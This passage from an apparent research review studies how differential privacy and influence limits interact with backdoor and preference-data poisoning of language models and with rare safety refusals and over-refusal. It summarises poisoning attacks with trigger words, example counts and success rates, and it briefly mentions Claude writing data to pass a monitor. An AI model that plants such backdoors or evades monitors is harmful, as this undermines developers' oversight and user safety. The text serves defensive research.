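Increasing the safety examples from 256 to 2,048 made little difference to harmful compliance, which was already low. When the examples used only the stock phrase, the increase cut compliance with harmless prompts from 48% to 16%, but when they used only reasons, compliance stayed at about 70%. Si and colleagues got a similar benefit by having GPT-4 add a short reflection on the request before each refusal. The reflections raised Llama-2-70B's compliance with harmless prompts from 64% to 96% without making the model less safe.

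One of Kim and Kim's experiments resembles a backdoor. They gave every refusal a reason, but added the stock phrase only when the request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot", which was the case in about 51 of the 256 safety examples. The trained model complied with 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", compared with 88% when no refusal had the stock phrase. The same thing happened with "drug", "kill" and "steal". The evidence is weaker for "money", because compliance fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock phrase was paired with a different word, and to 36% when it was paired with "money".

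So about fifty examples can link a single word to a response, whether an attacker or a careful safety team wrote them. An influence limit might weaken this accidental link, as DP-SGD did with the 67 texts containing "cf", and so reduce over-refusal. But it could also make over-refusal worse, because private training tends to keep what examples share and lose what is particular to each. The refusals share a stock phrase but give different reasons, so a model might keep "I'm sorry" and a few alarming words, and lose the reasons that help it tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Kim and Kim's experiments involved no influence limit, so it remains unknown which effect would be larger.

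### What a strict guarantee would do to these results

In An and colleagues' experiment, 100 demonstrations of refusal cut Llama's compliance on AdvBench from 65% to 8%, about an eightfold reduction. Suppose the developer wants the guarantee worked out earlier, that 250 poisoned examples can raise the rate of a harmful behaviour at most tenfold. This requires an ε of about 0.0092. If we ignore δ, the theorem of Ma and colleagues implies that at this ε, 100 demonstrations could reduce compliance by a factor of at most 2.5, to 26%. Reaching 8% would take at least 228 demonstrations.

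Studies of differentially private preference training use much looser settings, with ε between about 0.5 and 10. At these values, the theorem puts no useful limit on the effect of 100 demonstrations.

### Preference training with differential privacy

After learning from demonstrations, a model often goes through preference training, in which it sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one that people preferred. The prompts and choices can reveal personal information, so researchers have tried to add differential privacy at this stage.

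Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, tested several private optimisers at δ = 10⁻⁵. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers to 300 prompts. With their best method, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1.60 at ε = 0, 1.49 at ε = 1, 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. The preference data should have no effect at ε = 0, so training at ε = 1 apparently lowered the score, while training at ε = 3 worked about as well as training without privacy.

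The result at ε = 3 is hard to accept as reported. As the paper describes it, the algorithm clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so only the noise hides an unusual example. By the paper's formula, three passes through the data at ε = 3 need noise in every direction about seven times as large as the entire clipped gradient. It would be surprising if a model learned as well with that much noise as it did without privacy. The code may differ from the description, but then the stated ε may also be wrong.

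Even if the scores are sound, they don't measure safety. The training data was about following instructions and being helpful. The test prompts covered factual knowledge, reasoning, summarisation and creative writing, so a model could lose all its rare refusals and keep the same score. Chen and colleagues report no refusal rate.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the final model away from the private data altogether. Their method has three steps:

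1. Turn each private pair of answers into 20 numbers that describe how the preferred answer differs from the other one.
2. Sort the pairs into five clusters, and use DP-SGD to train a simple scoring rule for each cluster.
3. Have a language model write five answers to each of many public prompts, score them with one of the rules, and keep the best and worst as a new pair.

Gao and Yang train the final model only on the new pairs. One of the private datasets, Anthropic-HH, contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the final model's answer to the answer people had preferred. At ε = 2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 56.5% of these comparisons, while a model fine-tuned directly on the private data with DP-SGD won 37.0%. Without differential privacy, the figures were 57.5% and 38.7%.

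Privacy reduces performance so little here partly because the method learns so little from the private data. It fits five scoring rules with 20 weights each, or 100 weights in total. A preference for refusing some rare request could not form its own small cluster, because the method discards clusters with too few examples, so it would have to share a rule with thousands of unrelated preferences. The final model might still learn the refusal if the language model that writes the answers already refuses such requests. The refusal would then come from outside the private data, and the limit on each example's influence would not affect it. Gao and Yang's main results give a single win rate for each dataset, so they don't show whether this happened.

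Much of the quality comes from the model that writes the answers. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, Qwen-3-4B won 86.5% of comparisons when a model from its own family wrote the answers, but 51.7% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct did. The second figure is slightly below the 54.9% from direct private fine-tuning.

The same experiments give some idea of how much influence a single example keeps at a typical ε. Gao and Yang ran an attack that tries to tell which preference pairs a model was trained on. The last two columns give the chance that it ranks a pair from the training data above one that wasn't in it, where 50% is guessing. All the figures are for direct fine-tuning on OpenAssistant:

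| Model | Win rate before fine-tuning | Win rate, no DP | Win rate, ε = 4 | Attack, no DP | Attack, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48% | 59% | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7% | 34% | 30% | 65% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 59% | 46% | 70% | 62% |

Private fine-tuning kept between 60% and 86% of the improvement in win rate. The attack still performed well above chance, so individual pairs still had a detectable effect on the model. (For models trained on the synthetic pairs, the attack did no better than chance.) At ε = 4, a rare demonstration might therefore still teach the model something, and so might a poisoned example. However, a detectable effect is much weaker than a learned behaviour, and Gao and Yang did not plant any backdoors.

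Google's VaultGemma limits the influence of each training sequence earlier, during pretraining, which could affect refusals indirectly. Such a model essentially cannot state a fact that appears in only one training sequence. If only one short page explains why some combination of chemicals is dangerous, the model may not learn that there is a reason to refuse. Later demonstrations would then have to teach the danger as well as the refusal, even if the developer did not limit their influence.

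### An experiment that would measure both sides

Chen and colleagues tested private training on preferences, as did Gao and Yang, but neither group tested backdoors or rare refusals. Waheed and colleagues tested private training on a backdoor but taught no refusals. Luo and colleagues measured both backdoors and refusals, but the refusals they taught were not rare. None of these studies taught a backdoor and a rare refusal with the same number of examples, then measured how both changed as the limit on each example's influence tightened.

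Such a test need not be expensive. A developer could take a pretrained model with a few billion parameters and 20,000 ordinary instructions, and make four training sets: one with nothing added, one with 60 poisoned examples, one with 60 demonstrations of a rare refusal, and one with both. The developer would fine-tune on each set without a limit, with two levels of clipping alone, and with DP-SGD at ε = 8, 1 and 0.1. Repeating each combination five times would take 120 training runs. The developer needs the set with nothing added because a limit can make a model refuse less, or misbehave more, even without the added examples.

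The most important choice is which refusal to teach. It has to be one that the model doesn't already give, unlike the refusals in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which Llama had written itself. An invented rule would be safe to publish, and the model couldn't have learned it in pretraining. For example, the model might have to refuse any question about using two fictional chemicals together, but answer questions about either one alone. A second version could add an obvious sign of bad intent to the same requests. If the long-tail results carry over to language models, the model should be able to learn the second refusal under a tighter limit on each example's influence than it could the first, because the second shares a feature with common refusals.

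Each model would need four measurements:

- how often the trigger works on new prompts
- how often the model refuses new requests of the rare kind
- how often it refuses common harmful requests
- how often it refuses harmless look-alikes, such as questions about only one of the two chemicals

The developer should choose the learning rate separately for each limit, using only ordinary accuracy and known safety tests, and should include at least one attack designed to withstand clipping.

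If the backdoor works 3% of the time at ε = 8 and the model refuses 80% of the rare requests, the limit has mostly blocked the backdoor while preserving the refusals, at least for this attack and this refusal. If both rates are near 3%, the limit has only stopped the model from learning anything unfamiliar from 60 examples. The developer could then keep the 60 poisoned examples and add demonstrations until the model refuses again. Writing 100 demonstrations would be easy, but 5,000 may cause more over-refusal than the developer can accept, particularly if the refusals all begin with the same apology.

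## Exempting trusted safety data from the limit

Developers usually know which training examples their own staff wrote, so they could cap the influence of everything else and let the vetted safety demonstrations count in full. An influence limit alone can't distinguish a rare refusal from a planted document if their gradients look identical, but a developer can do so by checking a record of who wrote each example.

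To express this as a guarantee, divide the training data into an untrusted part $U$ and a trusted part $T$, and apply DP only to changes in $U$:

$$\Pr[M(U, T) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(U', T) \in S] + \delta,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ differ in one example and $T$ stays the same. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) uses the name semi-DP for such a guarantee. In that research, $T$ is public data that needs no privacy.

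Under ordinary DP, a developer who wants a guarantee against 250 poisoned examples needs at least 445 demonstrations to cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 60% to 1%. Moving the demonstrations into the trusted set $T$ removes this minimum, because nothing bounds the effect of changing $T$. The 250 poisoned examples still can't raise the rate of a harmful behaviour more than tenfold, compared with training on clean web data and the same demonstrations.

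Group-specific clipping also let some examples have more influence on the model than others, but an attacker could get examples into a favoured group by writing about its topic. To get examples into the trusted set $T$, the attacker would need access to the developer's staff, systems or suppliers.

### A capped stage, then ordinary safety training

The simplest version trains on web data with DP-SGD, then on the safety data without limiting each example's influence. The second stage does not weaken the guarantee, as long as it uses no untrusted data. Let $q(m)$ be the chance that the second stage turns a first-stage model $m$ into one that responds to the attacker's trigger. The overall chance of a backdoor is the average of $q$ over the possible first-stage models, and changing one web example can raise that average to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus δ.

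This is useful because harmless later training can strengthen a weak backdoor. If ε is small enough to give a meaningful bound, that bound also covers the finished model. The cap still limits what the model learns from the web about rare dangers.

### Different caps in one run

A developer could also train on both kinds of data at once. *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (2022) calls the privacy version of this problem mixed private learning. *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization* (2023) combines the two gradients at each step, and reports better convergence than with either kind of data alone. With a weight $w$ on the trusted data, the step follows

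$$g = w\, g_{\text{trusted}} + (1 - w)\, g_{\text{capped}}.$$

The weight can give demonstrations much more influence even if all gradients have the same maximum length. For example, if a batch has 518,000 web sequences, as in VaultGemma's training, plus 100 demonstrations with $w$ = 0.1, each demonstration can contribute up to 0.1/100 of the maximum length and each web sequence up to 0.9/518,000. The maximum for a demonstration is about 575 times as large as for a web sequence.

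*Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* found that rescaling the public gradients to the clipping limit improved results. Without rescaling, either the public or the private gradients may be much longer than the others and dominate training. The guarantee for the private data holds either way, so the developer can choose the scale that works best.

These results may not carry over to safety training. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) gives the expected step as $wG + (1-w)cG$, where $c$ is the shrinkage from clipping. Both terms use the same $G$ because the gradients from public and private data point in the same direction on average. But safety demonstrations are valuable because they teach something that the web data doesn't, and the gradients from ordinary chemistry answers might even oppose those from a refusal at every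 step.

### Many versions of each demonstration

A third option is to keep the limit on all the data and add more demonstrations. A developer who needs 445 demonstrations but has only 20 originals would need 23 versions of each, for a total of 460. This works only if the limit applies to each version separately. A limit on each contributor's total influence would cancel the benefit.

Exact copies would satisfy the same arithmetic, but varied versions are better because they can teach the model which requests to refuse. A new version adds to the lesson if it changes something that shouldn't affect the refusal, such as the language of the request or the stated job of the person asking, or if it covers a route to the same danger that the originals missed. A harmless version of the request with a helpful answer can teach the model where to stop refusing.

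Rewording "I can't help with that" in 23 ways mostly repeats the same lesson. Repetition can make up for a limit on each example's influence, but it doesn't help the model recognise new dangerous requests, and it may cause over-refusal. For example, if all 20 original examples mention a university laboratory and every reworded version keeps that detail, the model may learn to refuse questions about university laboratories.

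Variation also helps when models vote, because reworded versions have different hashes and so spread across the models, while exact copies all go to the same one. With 200 voters, 460 versions would reach an average of about 180. Nobody seems to have tested varied safety demonstrations under an influence limit. An attacker can also write 23 versions of a poisoned document just as easily.

### Requiring the model to learn every chosen example

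Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, go further than an exemption. Their method sets a requirement for each chosen example and increases the weight of any example that the model keeps failing. Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ misses its requirement, such as a minimum probability of refusing. The example also has a multiplier $\lambda_i$, and the training loss includes the penalty

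$$\kappa\left(\max\left(0,\ v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\kappa}\right)\right)^2,$$

where κ is a constant. The weight on the example's gradient is then $2\kappa v_i + \lambda_i$, or zero if that is negative. While the model misses the requirement, $\lambda_i$ grows in proportion to $v_i$. With κ = 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0 and grows by $v_i$ at each update, an example that misses by 0.5 starts with a weight of 1. If it still misses by 0.5 after ten updates, its weight is 6. Clipping does the opposite.

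In their safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues started from a Llama model with seven billion parameters that was helpful but refused nothing. They trained it to stay close to its original answers on ordinary instructions, subject to a minimum probability of refusing each unsafe prompt and a maximum probability of refusing each harmless one. They compared this with a requirement on the average example and with SafeDPO, an existing safety method:

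| Method | Win rate against the original model | Unsafe prompts refused | Answers judged harmless on another test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Requirement on the average, strictest setting shown | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Requirement on every example | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Requirement on every example, relaxed | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |

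The average requirement produced as many refusals as the individual requirements but lowered helpfulness by about four more points. The methods differed more in their worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the mean violation was 0.09 with individual requirements and 0.31 with an average one.

These experiments don't test rare lessons, because the safety data had about 12,000 examples, drawn equally from the three most common categories in a larger dataset. On a different safety dataset, the method changed the model's behaviour on training examples but hardly at all on new ones. A model forced to learn 20 unusual refusals might likewise memorise those 20 requests without learning to refuse similar ones.

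The method would also force the model to learn any poisoned example that got into the chosen set. The relaxed version lets an example miss its requirement in exchange for a penalty, which stops the multipliers of outliers from growing indefinitely. But it would also leave some rare lessons unlearned, since it can't distinguish mistaken examples that are hard to learn from refusals that are hard to learn.

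### Attacks on the exempt data

Exempting some data gives attackers a reason to target it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds the word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, which scores a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning.

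Poisoning 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, it scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5% of pairs, down from 73.3%. Without the trigger, it was about as accurate as before. Getting the backdoor into the chat model took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. Training for longer, or targeting only prompts about murder, lowered the amount needed to 3%.

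Direct preference optimisation (DPO, unrelated to DP) trains the chat model on preferences without a separate reward model, and seems easier to attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preferences installed a backdoor through DPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, an attack on a small model needed 2% of the preferences to be poisoned to work every time. It needed only 1% when 0.5% of the refusal examples used in earlier training, about 22 of 4,500, also contained the trigger and a harmful answer.

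A learned preference does not always change what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), training on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned raised the rate at which models favoured the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% in one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% in another. The answers these models generated for new prompts only partly reflected that preference.

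Still, it is easier to put text on the web than into a vetted dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that text posted in web comments ends up in training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept about 72% of the simulated posts, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Automated commenting could do this without anyone's trust, whereas a dishonest annotator needs far fewer examples but has to be hired first.

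The exemption should therefore cover only data from people the developer can identify and check. Feedback from anonymous users or a large pool of crowd workers would stay under the limit. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, which would make their attack harder for one person to carry out.

### Poison that vetting or later training misses

Searching safety data for harmful prompts would not expose Rando and Tramèr's attack, because safety data is supposed to contain them. Other poisoned data looks harmless, like the training data that Claude wrote to pass a monitor. In *Phantom Transfer*, a teacher model instructed to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to ordinary questions. When asked what an API is, for example, it wrote "A software intermediary". Researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to the country,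 but other models trained on the rest still came to favour it. None of the 11 defences tested consistently stopped such attacks, not even a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

This attack depends on the poisoned share of the data. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 among 10,000, and most of the experiments used only poisoned data. A few poisoned examples in a human-written dataset would probably do little. But if a developer has one language model write all 460 versions of their demonstrations, a hidden trait in that model could affect nearly all of them. The developer has to vet the model that writes the examples as well as the people who use it.

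Ordinary safety training may also fail to remove a backdoor that the model has already learned from the web. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a small amount of poisoned preference data revived a backdoor that clean preference training had deactivated but not removed. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that still worked more than half the time after further training on 10,000 preference examples. Those examples were about mathematics, so this is weak evidence about safety training.

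Graf and colleagues found that clean training removed more of the poisoning's effect from larger models. They had poisoned the pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Instruction training that included safety data left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

These results are a reason to limit the influence of each web example, so that later training has less to undo. Trusted examples are exempt from the limit, so their full influence can also help correct any backdoor that remains.

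### Rewriting the examples

A developer can instead change the content of the examples without limiting their influence. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. For each one, their method finds the three most similar examples in a harmless dataset and shows them to the rewriter to demonstrate safe phrasing.

They tested five backdoor attacks on four language models, with poison in half of the 800 training examples. Attack success averaged 74.6% without a defence, 41.0% with plain paraphrasing and 30.7% with their method. They prove that showing the rewriter harmless examples makes a harmless result more likely, but they don't establish how likely. The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training on 5,000 examples, 2% of which were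 malicious, and with 72.0% afterwards. Rewriting reduced this to 33.4%.

Rewriting could easily erase a rare safety lesson. The rewriter is told that an attacker has added harmful content, and is asked to remove any malicious intent without refusing. But a safety demonstration needs a harmful request, and the rewriter might turn a question about making a nerve agent into one about protective equipment. If the refusal stays, the model learns to refuse a harmless question, and if the rewriter replaces the refusal too, the lesson is lost. Adding more demonstrations would not help, because the rewriter would change those as well. Halloran and Bhatt tested the effect of rewriting on seven general benchmarks, none of which measures refusals.

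Lessons in ordinary prose might survive rewriting better. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims an attacker had planted. Rewriting might keep a chemist's clear warning about a dangerous mixture about as often as it kept those claims, but it might also keep other poisoned text that is well written.

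Here too, the developer could exempt the trusted demonstrations and rewrite only the untrusted data. This exemption would not protect a warning that exists only on the chemist's own website, unless the safety staff found it and wrote their own demonstrations from it. Otherwise, the warning would go through the same rewriter and be subject to the same influence limit as an attacker's page.
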